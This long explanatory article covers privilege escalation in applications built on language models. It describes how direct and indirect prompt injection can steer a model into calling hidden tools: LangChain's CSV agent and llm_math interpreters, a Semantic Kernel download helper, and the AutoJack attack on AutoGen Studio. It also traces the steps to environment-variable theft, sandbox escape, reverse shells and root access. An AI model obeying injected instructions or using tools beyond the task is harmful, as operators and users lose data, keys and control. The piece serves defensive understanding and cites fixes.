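# Privilege escalation in applications built on language models: how a prompt reaches tools the interface never exposed

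## Interface, model and tools: how these applications are built and what privilege means in them

Many companies now put a language model behind an ordinary web page. A customer types a question about an order, or an analyst asks which region sold most last month, and the model answers in plain English. It often can't answer from its stored knowledge alone, so developers connect it to tools, which are functions that search a document store, query a database, send an email or run program code. The page usually shows a text box but none of these tools.

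In computer security, privilege escalation means that a person or program gains access or performs an action that nobody granted to them. In an application built on a language model, this can happen without a stolen password. Text that a user types, or that appears in a document the model reads, can steer the model into calling a tool that runs with the server's rights. Practitioners disagree about whether to prevent this at the message or the model, in the tool's code, around the code interpreter, or by limiting the rights the model holds.

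### One request, step by step

Take a page where sales staff ask questions about a table of orders. The path of a question through it follows the outline that Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, give for web applications that run code. (RCE is remote code execution, an outsider's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine.)

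An employee logs in and asks for the average order value in March. The page sends the question to the company's server, where a framework inserts it into a prompt template, which is prewritten text that explains the task to the model. The framework is a library, such as LangChain, that application developers use to connect models to tools. The server sends the completed prompt to the model, which often runs on another company's machines. The model returns a few lines of Python that would compute the average, and the framework runs them and packages the result for the page to display. Liu and colleagues point out that there is "no direct interaction between users and the LLM", because the framework handles what passes between them in both directions.

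This machinery can be split into two layers. The application layer is the conventional software around the model: the web page, the login, the input checks and the code that passes messages on. The reasoning layer is the model and the loop that turns its output into tool calls.

| Step | What happens | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user logs in and types a question; the software checks the input | Application layer |
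| 2 | Server code places the question in the prompt template and sends it on | Application layer |
| 3 | The model emits a proposed tool call | Reasoning layer |
| 4 | The loop parses the proposal and calls the function it names | Reasoning layer |
| 5 | The function runs | Tool: ordinary code, usually under the server's account |
| 6 | The loop returns the result to the model, which emits another call or a final text | Reasoning layer |
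| 7 | Server code formats the text and the page displays it | Application layer |

The input checks run at step 1, and the powerful action happens at step 5. In between, the model turns an English sentence into program text that did not exist when the checks ran.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a structured request containing the name of a tool and its arguments in JSON, a standard text format for data. The developer's program extracts the arguments, performs the operation and sends the output back as a further message. The program repeats this cycle as long as the replies contain tool requests, and stops when a reply ends for some other reason, normally because it holds the final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps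 and also leaves execution to the application. The model never receives the tool's source code, only a description of the tool and, later, its output.

Every effect on the outside world therefore comes from ordinary code, and an operating system decides what that code may do by the account it runs under. A web server process has such an account and usually also holds credentials, such as a database password and keys for other services. A function that the loop calls inside that process inherits all of this. When the function opens a file, the operating system checks whether the server's account may open it, but cannot detect that a stranger's sentence led to the attempt. A Python REPL is a tool that runs whatever Python code it receives and returns the result, so that code can reach whatever the server can reach unless somebody has restricted its access.

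Tools presented to the model in much the same way may have very different rights, depending on where they run. Anthropic runs some tools on its own machines, including web search and one code execution tool, and code executed there does not use the application's server account. For shell commands, Anthropic publishes only the tool's description, and the developer's own application executes the command. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool traffic goes to functions that developers wrote and run themselves.

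### A tool without a button

The tool registry is the list of functions that the software tells the model it can call. With OpenAI's models, developers usually declare it in each request the server makes. Each entry has a name, a description of when to use the function, and a schema that formally defines the function's arguments. OpenAI then inserts these definitions into the system message, the part of the prompt that carries the developer's instructions.

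The web page is not part of that request. Removing a button, or never adding one, changes what a person can click but does not change the registry.

Developers can also register a tool without realizing it. Liu and colleagues trace an example in LangChain, a function called `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which builds an assistant for questions about tables. A single call to it loads a Python interpreter tool, sets up the prompt templates and returns the finished assistant. The chain of calls ends at `exec`, the Python built-in that runs text as code. Security engineers call a point in a program where data has a powerful effect a sink. The developer of the sales page wanted a table assistant and also got an interpreter, though users may see no sign of it on the page.

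A schema gives less protection when the tool is an interpreter. It can force the model's output into the right shape, so that a function expecting a date receives a date. But an interpreter takes text as its argument, so a harmful program fits the schema as well as a harmless one.

A model can even reach a tool that is missing from the first prompt. With OpenAI's tool search, an application can hold back rarely used tools and load them when the model searches for them. OpenAI suggests having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn to improve accuracy, and does not present this number as a security measure.

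Security engineers have long advised against assuming that an attacker will never learn that something like the interpreter exists. The classic statement is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, which holds that protection should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers. It appears in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and Levchenko (2017) reproduces the tutorial's design principles in *Principles*, for a university security course. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, similarly assume an adversary who knows the system's architecture and all its tools.

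### Instructions and data in one prompt

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it to the model directly (direct injection) or put it in content the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file (indirect injection). The term dates from 2022, and at first people mostly thought of direct injection, where a user tries to get a chatbot to break its rules.

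Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that applications had begun to fetch material for the model to work on, and that anyone able to plant text in that material could steer the model without interacting with the application. They found, for example, that instructions on a web page, invisible to visitors, affected Bing Chat when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. An attacker can also email the text to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail. A simpler method is to get people to copy a snippet from a website and paste it into a chatbot.

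In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection works by comparing it with an older flaw. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form field, a carelessly written program pastes it into a query, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command. This is possible because a database treats commands and values as different kinds of thing.

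A prompt does not separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the user's question and any fetched document all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. David C gives the example of a recruiting system that asks a model to score a CV. If the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the CV in its text, the model receives it in the same sequence as the recruiter's request and may follow it. Developers can mark some passages as data, and laboratories can train models to give the developer's instructions priority. Both make an attack less likely to succeed. David C argues that neither creates a boundary, because both impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it, and that the problem may never be fully solved.

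Tool use increases this vulnerability because tool results go back into the same sequence. A search result that arrives at step 6 of the table can influence the next call at step 3, after the check at step 1 has finished.

The mechanism is well established, but it is less clear how serious the threat is in practice. OWASP (2026), a community project that ranks software risks, issued a new list for language-model applications in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place, even though practitioners are more concerned about it than the record of real incidents would suggest. The ranking is based more on expert judgement than on a count of attacks.

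### Privilege and the confused deputy

In classical computer security, a system grants permissions to principals, the users and programs it can tell apart and hold to account. Ji and colleagues use Linux and Unix to illustrate the two standard directions of escalation. Escalation is horizontal when a user exploits a bug to open another user's files, and vertical when a user exploits one to become root, the account that may do anything.

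Some escalations require no such bug. A program with more rights than its caller can be led to use them on the caller's behalf. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. For example, an Android app without permission to see the user's location may get the location through the system settings app, which has that permission.

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in the compiler's directory. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because of its licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing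 records.

Hardy finds the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse the whole directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy argues that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, and had no way to state which it was using for a given file.

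Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse of a privilege. Hardy's compiler needed to write only its statistics file but had permission to write to the whole directory. With the narrower permission, it could not have overwritten the billing records. A user could still have made it overwrite the statistics file by naming that file for output, and Hardy notes that the statistics file needs protection too. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it does not prevent a user from tricking the deputy into misusing the privileges it still has.

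The sales page has the same structure as the compiler. Its server process acts on the user's request but has its own account, and when the loop runs a tool, the call need not record whether it relies on the user's authority or the process's. The process needs to read only one table to answer questions about orders. If its account can also write files and read the payroll database, the design violates least privilege even if no one attacks it.

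David C argues that a language model is a worse confused deputy than Hardy's because it is "inherently confusable". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce how often an attack succeeds and how much it achieves. For a system that calls tools, David C advises assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. That standard suits the sales page, whose tools include a Python interpreter.

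### Two meanings of escalation

Writers on language-model systems use "privilege escalation" in two senses, and they do not always say which.

In the first sense, the system does more than the user is entitled to. Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) describes an assistant that lets logged-in customers search their own transactions. The model fills in all the search tool's arguments: the dates, the search term and the customer number. If a customer mentions somebody else's number in the question, the model may copy it into the call. The transaction service can refuse the request if the call carries the customer's own identity. But if the application uses one service identity for all its customers, the service treats the request as valid and answers it, so an attacker can try one number after another.

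In the second sense, used by Ji and colleagues, escalation is any action beyond the minimum that the user's intended task requires. Their example is a smart home in which guests may leave messages and owners may also open the front door. The owner asks the assistant to read out recent messages, and an instruction to open the door reaches the model along with that request. A check of the owner's rights would allow the door to be opened, but doing so is still escalation because reading messages doesn't require it. Ji and colleagues combined a request and an injected instruction of this kind in one prompt and found the attack still quite feasible against a model specially trained to resist injection.

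The two senses can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a guest types a plain request to open the door. The guest has no right to do that, so it is escalation in the first sense. But the request does need the door tool, so on a literal reading of the second sense, nothing has gone beyond the task. Ji and colleagues still include direct injection by malicious users in their list of attacks. That seems right, but it works only if "the task" means something the system's owner intended for guests, and specifying that in advance is hard. The hidden interpreter on the sales page is an easier case, because reading the server's password file exceeds both what the staff may do and what averaging the March orders requires.

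In practice, much depends on whether the attacker is the user or someone who wrote text the model reads. When the attacker is the user, the login at least identifies the account behind the message, and the victims are the operator and the other customers. Limiting each tool to the user's own rights prevents most of the harm, because requests that exceed those rights fail. When the attacker wrote something the model reads, the user is innocent and may well be the victim. A filter on the text box finds nothing, because the typed message is harmless. Limiting tools to the user's rights doesn't stop the attack either, because those are the rights the attacker wants to use. A defence against this attacker has to check where the text in the prompt came from, or whether the task called for the action. Text that a user copies from a hostile website and pastes into the box doesn't fit neatly into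 either case, because the application receives it as the user's own words.

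## How an ordinary-looking message reaches a hidden tool

Suppose the sales page answers questions about a spreadsheet of orders, which the server keeps as a CSV file (a plain-text table with commas between the columns). The page's only control is a text box. The developer built it by calling one LangChain function, `create_csv_agent`, with a model and the file's name. The function loaded a Python REPL and added it as the only entry in the tool registry.

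Suppose an employee types, "How many orders are there?" LangChain's tutorial for this function, *CSV Agent*, shows what happens to a similar question about the number of rows in a file of Titanic passengers. The model wrote that it needed to count the rows, named the tool `python_repl_ast`, and supplied the input `len(df)`, a Python expression for the length of the table. The framework ran the expression and returned 891, and the model wrote a one-sentence answer. On a web page, the employee would normally see only that answer. Even counting rows needs the Python interpreter, so the developer could not simply remove it and keep the assistant.

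Another message, also in plain English, arrives through the same box and asks for the names of the files in the folder where the server program runs. If the model complies, it names the same tool and supplies a different short piece of Python. The framework runs that code too and returns the file names as the answer. The list may be worthless to an attacker, but the code that produced it had nothing to do with the spreadsheet, and code that reads a password file could run the same way.

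### Why both messages pass the checks

Before either message reaches the model, the application layer runs its input checks. Four common ones would treat the two messages like this:

| Check | What it tests | Question about orders | Request for server files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The message is under, say, 500 characters | Passes | Passes |
| Type | The message is plain text, with no attachment or web markup | Passes | Passes |
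| Login | The sender has a valid session as a member of the sales staff | Passes | Passes |
| Forbidden words | The message contains no code fragment from a list, such as `exec` or `DROP TABLE` | Passes | Passes, because the request is an English sentence |

The two messages differ only in the programs the model writes from them, after these checks have run. The login identifies the sender, which will help anyone who later investigates the logs, but it lets both messages through because sales staff are allowed to use the text box. Lists of forbidden words suit older web applications, where an attacker had to type the harmful code into the field. Here the attacker can describe the code, and the model writes it after the filter has run.

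A longer list would not help much. Liu and colleagues point out that different prompts can lead a model to write the same code, which makes it hard to protect an application by inspecting prompts. The list would have to cover every way of describing an unwanted program. It would also block legitimate questions, such as those that staff at a trading company ask about imports, because `import` is the Python keyword for loading a library.

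Parsing the model's reply, at step 4 of the earlier table, adds little protection because both programs fit the interpreter's schema. LangChain's table assistant also stops after 15 rounds of the loop by default. This limit prevents an endless run, but the model can still write a series of programs, reading the output of each before writing the next.

The model is the remaining safeguard, because the prompt template instructs it to work with a table and a well-trained model may refuse to do anything else. If it doesn't refuse, nothing later in the path checks whether its program concerns the table. LangChain's code passes the table to the interpreter as a variable called `df`, but doesn't limit the program to working on it.

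The attacker may also be someone who never sees the page. By default, LangChain's table assistant copies the first five rows of the table into the prompt to show the model what the columns contain. Suppose one column holds delivery notes that customers typed when they ordered. An instruction in one of those five rows would reach the model with every question an employee asked. An instruction further down would reach it only when a program's output included that row.

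### A calculator built on an interpreter

The sales page is an invented example, but researchers documented an early real case of the same weakness in LangChain's `llm_math`, a calculator that accepted mathematical problems in ordinary language. It was a chain, LangChain's name for a component that puts the user's text into a prompt template, sends it to the model and passes the model's output to another service, in this case a Python interpreter. If a user asked for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers, the model would write code to compute it and the interpreter would run the code.

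NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested the chain with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes how the team entered an instruction containing its own code where the chain expected a math problem. The model repeated the code, and the interpreter ran it and displayed the contents of a file. The attack required only the ability to ask the chain a question. NVIDIA expected that other models would need slightly different wording.

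NVIDIA explains the flaw by comparing the actual trust boundary with the one the design assumed. A trust boundary is the line in a system beyond which software accepts what it receives without checking it again. Anyone who can put text into the prompt may be able to determine the model's output, so that output must be treated as untrusted, like the user's text. The actual boundary is therefore directly in front of the interpreter, where `llm_math` did not sanitise anything. Its design placed the boundary between the user's text and the model's output, on the assumption that the template would keep the model to mathematics and its output could go straight to the interpreter as if the developer had written it.

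Two other LangChain chains had the same structure without a Python interpreter. One let the model compose requests to a web service, and the team got it to fetch a different address from the one the developer had configured. This is server-side request forgery, in which the request comes from the server and can reach whatever the server can. The other chain let the model write database queries, and the team got the chain to execute their SQL. A code interpreter is the most powerful example of a wider problem, in which a chain passes text from the model to a service that acts on it.

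Several people found the `llm_math` flaw independently. The first public report to LangChain came on January 30, 2023, and two more followed in February. When LangChain did not act immediately, NVIDIA requested a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, at the end of March. *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 as vulnerable. NVIDIA reports that version 0.0.141 fixed the exploit its team had found. LangChain later removed all three chains from its core library.

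The test used only one model, from 2022, so it doesn't show that current models would copy out hostile code as readily. The finding about where the boundary lies is more durable because it doesn't depend on the model. A better model makes hostile code less likely to reach the interpreter, but the interpreter will still run whatever arrives.

### An interpreter inside a convenience function

With `llm_math`, a developer could at least guess that a component for calculations might run code. The function behind the sales page has a less revealing name. `create_csv_agent` suggests an assistant that reads a file, and the interpreter sits several calls below it:

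1. `create_csv_agent` loads the file and calls `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, the table function described earlier. (pandas is a widely used Python library for handling them.)
2. `create_pandas_dataframe_agent` creates a `PythonAstREPLTool`, which is the Python REPL, and gives it to the assistant.
3. When the model names this tool, the framework passes the model's text to the tool's `_run` method.
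4. `_run` passes the text to `exec`, the sink at the end of the chain.

In LangChain's source code, the second function always starts its list of tools with the interpreter. A developer can add more tools after it, but the function has no option to leave it out.

The link between the assistant and the interpreter's `_run` method is also hard to find by reading the code. Liu and colleagues describe it as an implicit call because no line in the convenience function mentions `_run`, and the two are connected only through class inheritance. To follow such links, they had to add special rules to an existing analysis program, PyCG. Without their changes, PyCG ran for more than 24 hours on LangChain, which had over 1,600 Python files, and produced no result. Their tool, LLMSmith, found 20 vulnerabilities across 11 frameworks.

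LangChain disclosed this in its documentation. The *CSV Agent* tutorial notes near the top that the function ultimately runs Python written by the model, and that "this can be bad if the LLM generated Python code is harmful". A later version, LangChain's *CSV*, repeats the note word for word, although LangChain had by then moved the function to a separate package for experimental code. LangChain's *Pandas Dataframe integration* still had a very similar note in July 2026. A developer who reads the documentation will therefore know about the interpreter, but the employee at the text box won't, and neither will a colleague who reviews only the page.

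LangChain eventually added a stronger measure than a note. The table function now stops with an error unless the developer turns on a setting called `allow_dangerous_code`, which is off by default. According to the accompanying notice, developers should run the function in a specially sandboxed environment and avoid using it with untrusted inputs or elevated permissions. The setting makes it much harder to load the interpreter without noticing, but it may be less effective at making developers build the sandbox. The usage example in LangChain's code comments omits the setting, so anyone who copies it gets the error, and they can clear it by turning on the setting named in the error message.

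The measure also depends on who writes the call. Langflow is a program for building assistants from ready-made components called nodes, one of which is CSV Agent. NIST's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that Langflow's developers had written `allow_dangerous_code=True` into the node itself. Anyone who used the node got the Python REPL automatically, and an attacker could use prompt injection to run Python and operating-system commands on the server. According to OSV (2026), a public database of flaws in open-source software, Langflow offered no option to disable this. The OSV entry recommends turning the setting off by default or removing it, or, if users need the feature, adding a visible switch that is off by default. Version 1.8.0 fixed the flaw.

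LangChain called for a deliberate decision, and the Langflow developers made it once for everyone who would later use the node. Those users were also developers, at least in the sense that they were building an application, but they never saw the warning. Each framework built on top of another adds a place where someone can make such a decision for later users without passing on the warning.

### A helper that became a tool by accident

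In the LangChain cases, the model was meant to have an interpreter. A flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for connecting models to applications, accidentally gave the model access to a function.

Developers using Semantic Kernel group functions into plugins. Microsoft's *What is a Plugin?* explains that a developer adds the attribute `[KernelFunction]` to a function in the source code to mark it as callable by a model. According to Microsoft's *Function Choice Behaviors*, the framework then sends the model a description of every marked function in every registered plugin, unless the developer specifies a shorter list. The one-line attribute therefore puts a function in the tool registry.

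`SessionsPythonPlugin`, a plugin included with Semantic Kernel, runs Python for the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud with its own file system. Code in the sandbox cannot access the host, the machine where the application runs. But applications often need to move files in and out of the sandbox, for example to give the interpreter a spreadsheet or collect a finished chart. The plugin's helper functions for this have to run on the host because they read and write files there.

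In the framework's version for .NET, Microsoft's software platform, one of these helpers, `DownloadFileAsync`, had the `[KernelFunction]` attribute. Microsoft described the consequences in May 2026. The framework advertised the helper and its parameters to the model as a callable tool. One parameter, `localFilePath`, set where on the host the function would save the file. Developers normally set such a path in code, but now the model supplied it, so anyone who could steer the model could control it. The function did not check the path or restrict it to a directory.

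An attacker could combine two tools to get out of the sandbox. An injected instruction would first have the model use the interpreter to create a harmful script, which would exist only in the sandbox and could do nothing to the host. A second instruction would have the model call `DownloadFileAsync` to save the script in the host's Windows Startup folder, so that Windows would run it the next time a user signed in. The attacker would not need a flaw in the sandbox itself, because the application's own tool would copy the file to the host.

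The corresponding upload function accepted any path on the host in both the .NET and Python versions of Semantic Kernel, so a prompt injection could use it to copy a sensitive file, such as a login key, into the sandbox, where the model's code could read it.

Microsoft fixed the download flaw by removing the attribute, so the framework no longer presented the function to the model and the model could no longer call it. Microsoft states that this change alone breaks the attack chain. For applications whose own code calls the function, it also added a check that works out the full path and compares it with a list of permitted directories. NIST's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026), which appeared in February, lists 1.71.0 as the first fixed version. For people who could not upgrade, it suggests a filter that inspects each call to the upload and download functions and allows only approved paths.

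NIST's entry classifies the flaw as path traversal, an old type of vulnerability in which a program fails to keep a file path inside the intended directory. Microsoft instead calls the exposure of the tool the root cause and describes the path check as defence in depth. Microsoft's account seems more useful here. A developer's own code could safely use a function that saves files to any location, provided the developer chooses the location. The missing check became dangerous when the attribute let the model choose it. Still, the check would have made the same mistake much less dangerous, which is a good reason to check paths as well as limit which tools are exposed.

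The dangerous tool in this application was a file-copying helper with a harmless name. A reviewer looking for hidden interpreters would have found one, seen that it ran in a sandbox, and perhaps stopped before checking the helper. In the same article, Microsoft disclosed another Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-26030, in which an ordinary search tool evaluated its argument as code.

### A browser on the same machine as a private service

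A tool can also be dangerous because of where it runs. In June 2026, Microsoft published an attack called AutoJack, in which the assistant used its web browser as intended.

The target was AutoGen Studio, a program for trying out assistants built with AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft Research. Developers run it on their own computers. It can start tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and to start one it has to launch a program. It accepted instructions to do so over a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection of the kind web pages use for live updates. The WebSocket listened on localhost, the address through which programs on one computer reach each other. AutoGen Studio had three weaknesses that together opened this service to outsiders:

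- It decided whether to accept a connection by looking at its origin, the site that the connecting page came from, and accepted only localhost. This keeps out a hostile page in a person's ordinary browser. Microsoft found that it did not keep out a page that the assistant's browser had loaded on the same computer.
- The login system skipped the MCP addresses, because its designers expected the code that handled those connections to check the caller. That code never did so. A developer who turned on one of the login options protected the rest of the program but not this part.
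- The service took the command it should run from the web address of the request. It did not check whether the command would start an MCP server or some entirely different program.

To test the attack, Microsoft built a small assistant that summarised web pages. When someone entered the address of the attacker's page in the assistant's web address field, the assistant opened the page in its browser, and a script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio and sent it a command. AutoGen Studio then opened the Windows calculator on the developer's screen, with the rights of the developer's account. It could have launched a harmful program in the same way.

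Microsoft's explanation of the origin check is hard to follow. Microsoft attributes the result to the browser running on the same computer, but also says that a script's origin is the page the assistant visited, which would be the attacker's site. The demonstration is better evidence, since it shows the whole chain working on one computer.

Microsoft calls the browsing assistant a confused deputy, and the comparison with Hardy's compiler is close. An outsider could not connect to the service directly, so the outsider's page used the assistant, which could connect because of where it ran. The model did less here than in any of the other attacks. It wrote no harmful code and chose no harmful argument. Someone asked for a summary of a page, the model called its browser to load it, and the page's script carried out the rest of the attack. Microsoft notes that its product for detecting prompt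 injection might catch text that steers an assistant to a hostile page, but does not intercept the script that runs afterwards. If the user supplies the address in good faith, there may be no injected instruction to detect.

The repair limited access to the service and did not restrict the browser. AutoGen Studio now stores the command on the server under a random identifier and refuses connections that give an unknown identifier, so a caller can no longer put a command in the web address. Requests to the MCP addresses also go through the normal login system.

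Few people were exposed to this attack. Microsoft stated that the vulnerable component was never part of a release on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages. It had inspected the current stable release, 0.4.2.2, and did not find the component. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed this for the stable release but found the vulnerable code in two pre-release builds on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, which the standard installer does not choose unless the user asks for them. People who had built the program from its public source code during the affected period were also exposed. Microsoft presented the attack as research and reported no use of it by real attackers.

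### The callable functions set the limit

Someone who studied only the interface would have misjudged each of these applications. The interfaces offered a box for questions about a table, a calculator, a sandboxed assistant and a page summariser. A message's reach depended on which functions the software let the model call and on what each function could do from where it ran. AutoJack shows why the second condition matters, because its list of tools included a browser but would not have revealed the service on localhost that the browser could reach.

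In Semantic Kernel's .NET version, a developer can limit the functions the framework sends to the model by naming them. An application that listed only the code-execution function would not have sent `DownloadFileAsync` to the model, even before the repair. Microsoft's guidance recommends importing only the necessary plugins, though its stated reasons are that the model then makes fewer mistaken calls and processes less text.

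Developers who work in both versions of the framework can misread this setting. An empty list gives the model no functions in .NET, but in Python an empty list of functions to include has no effect. The model still gets every function unless another filter applies, and turning tools off requires a separate option. The page would look the same either way, so it is safer to inspect the list the server sends to the model than to infer it from the settings.

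Even a correct list does not help the sales page much, because the list already has only one entry, which runs any Python program the model writes.

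## What an attacker gains from the interpreter, and how many applications were exposed

The Python that the model writes for the sales page runs inside the server process with the same permissions, so what an attacker gains depends on what that process can access.

### What the code inherits

The login lets an employee ask about orders, but code running in the server process can do far more. The server's account has to read the spreadsheet, and it can usually also read the application's source code, configuration and logs. Liu and colleagues, who built LLMSmith, also list the machine's remote login settings and details of its operating system and network, which would help an attacker plan the next step.

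Environment variables are settings that a process receives when it starts. Developers often put passwords and keys there to keep them out of the source code, which more people can see. An attacker who can run code in the process can still read them, because any code there can list the variables. *LLM4Shell*, a talk by Liu, Li and colleagues at the Black Hat Asia security conference, reported that most applications kept their OpenAI key either in an environment variable or in the source code. Anyone who copies such a key can use the model from any computer, at the owner's expense, until the owner cancels the key.

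If the sales page fetched its orders from a database, the process would also hold the database password. The model's code could log in with that password and run its own queries, and the database couldn't distinguish them from the application's. Firewalls often let a company's web server connect to internal services that refuse outside connections, so code running on the server may be able to reach those services too.

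One process often serves many people at once, so its memory may hold their questions, uploaded files and the tokens that keep them logged in. Code running in the same process can reach all of this data.

If the developer instead runs the interpreter as a separate process under a weaker account, it loses direct access to the server's memory and perhaps to most of its files. It may help less to put the whole application in a container, a packaged environment that separates a program from the rest of the machine. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind LLMSmith, point out in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* that an attacker who runs code inside the container may still steal the application's API key or delete user data from its database. The application needs both to do its job, so the container can't simply block access to them.

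### Harm to other users

An attacker who gains code execution can change what an application's other users receive, whereas one who gets a chatbot to break its rules usually affects only their own conversation. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on copies of real applications installed on their own machines, so no actual users were at risk. In each case they used code execution to rewrite the application's main source file.

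One change replaced the answers to questions about a CSV file with "I don't know!" An attacker could just as easily have inserted false figures or links to a fraudulent site. Another change targeted applications that ask users for their own API key for the model. The altered program sent each key to the attacker but otherwise worked normally, so victims saw no sign of the theft. In the last demonstration, the page displayed a message saying that users needed a "secret token" and offered a file supposedly containing it. The file was malware, and users who trusted the site would have had good reason to open it.

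All three attacks required permission to write to the application's own files. A web server rarely needs that permission while running, so a developer could remove it and block these versions of the attacks. Code inside the process might still alter the program in memory, but a restart would undo the change.

### From the server's account to the administrator's

So far the attacker has gone from a chat user's rights to those of the server process, without exploiting any flaw in the operating system. The attacker may then escalate further, from the server process to root, the administrator's account.

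Between the two, an attacker often sets up a reverse shell. A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, and in a reverse shell the compromised server opens a connection to the attacker's machine and takes commands from it. Many firewalls allow this because they block only incoming connections. The attacker no longer has to phrase each step as a question to the model, and can keep access for longer. The shell runs under the server's account, so the attacker gains no additional rights.

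To become root, the attacker normally needs another weakness, such as a bug in the kernel (the core of the operating system) or a careless setting. SUID, for example, is a mark on a program file that makes the program run with the file owner's rights, whoever starts it. Linux needs this for a few tasks, such as letting people change their own passwords. But if an administrator sets it on the wrong program, anyone with an ordinary account may be able to use that program to act as root, much as Hardy's user did with the compiler.

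In the LLMSmith tests, Liu and colleagues gained root access in four applications. According to their fuller analysis, two had bad SUID settings and the other two were already running as root, so an attacker only had to get past the model in those two. Elsewhere, they attribute all four cases to SUID.

Root access lets an attacker read the files of every account on the machine, tamper with its logs and attack other applications that share it. The attacker did not need root access to get the API key and the database password, because the server process already had them.

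### MathGPT

MathGPT was a public web page that answered mathematical questions with GPT-3, an OpenAI model. It ran on Streamlit, a service for building and hosting small Python applications. GPT-3 was poor at exact arithmetic, so the application had it write Python for each question and then ran the code, as LangChain's `llm_math` did. It displayed both the code and the answer. The page had no control for running Python, but the displayed code was a strong hint that the application could run it.

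PromptRiskDB's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection* describes how Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp carried out the exercise. Stumpp tried various questions and suspected from the output that the application ran whatever GPT-3 wrote. A harmless instruction to print a short text confirmed it. Another plain-English request made the model write code that displayed the server's environment variables, including the application's GPT-3 key.

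Stumpp then asked for a computation that would never finish. The model wrote an endless loop, the application ran it and stopped responding, and eventually the server restarted. PromptRiskDB doesn't record whether a person or an automatic process restarted it. The interpreter uses the same processor time and memory that the application needs to serve everyone else, so an attacker can disable the application without stealing anything. The weakness was still common years later. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes tests of 20 widely used open-source assistants with AgentDoS, a program that writes plain-language prompts to make an assistant use up its resources. AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws of this type in 16 of the 20.

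MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that someone who stole the key could have charged their own use of GPT-3 to MathGPT's account. Stumpp reported the problem to the MathGPT and Streamlit teams. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the teams began to filter certain prompts and replaced the key.

The key had to be replaced once a stranger had seen it, and replacing it made the old one useless. The filter is a weaker fix, for the same reason that a list of forbidden words does little to protect the sales page. AVID's entry mentions no change to how the application ran code or where it kept its key.

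### How LLMSmith searched

MathGPT was only one application, so Liu and colleagues wanted to know how widespread the flaw was, first in the frameworks and then in applications people had put online.

For the frameworks, they used static analysis, which examines source code without running it. LLMSmith starts at a sink such as `exec` and searches the framework's files for text that might be a call to it. It maps the calls in only those files, finds the functions that lead to the sink, and then searches for calls to those functions. It repeats this until it reaches a function that an application developer would use directly. Because it never maps the entire framework, it processed all 11 frameworks in about 44 seconds. It found 51 call chains, including the one from `create_csv_agent` to `exec`. Most were short, but the longest had 12 calls.

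A chain shows that one function can lead to another, but not that an attacker's text can reach the last one, so the team checked each chain by hand. They could use 44 of the 51 to run arbitrary code. In some of the others, LLMSmith had failed to distinguish two functions with the same name, or the attacker could not control what reached the sink.

Many chains lead to the same flaw, and the team counted 20 vulnerabilities in all. Nineteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. All 20 were in ten of the frameworks, and the team found none in the eleventh, Auto-GPT, which ran the model's code in a container. A prompt was enough to trigger 17 of them, while the other three required a hostile file or a direct request to the framework's programming interface. Developers had confirmed 17 of the 20 when the team published, and 13 had CVEs.

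### What happened to the 51 applications

To find applications, the team searched GitHub for six of the vulnerable functions and got 453 projects. They looked in the project descriptions for web addresses where the applications were running, and discarded applications that didn't work or didn't really use the function. This left 24 open-source applications. To find closed-source ones, they searched two directories of AI products for words typical of the project descriptions, such as "csv" and "data analysis". After they dropped products that required payment or a complicated registration, among others, 27 remained.

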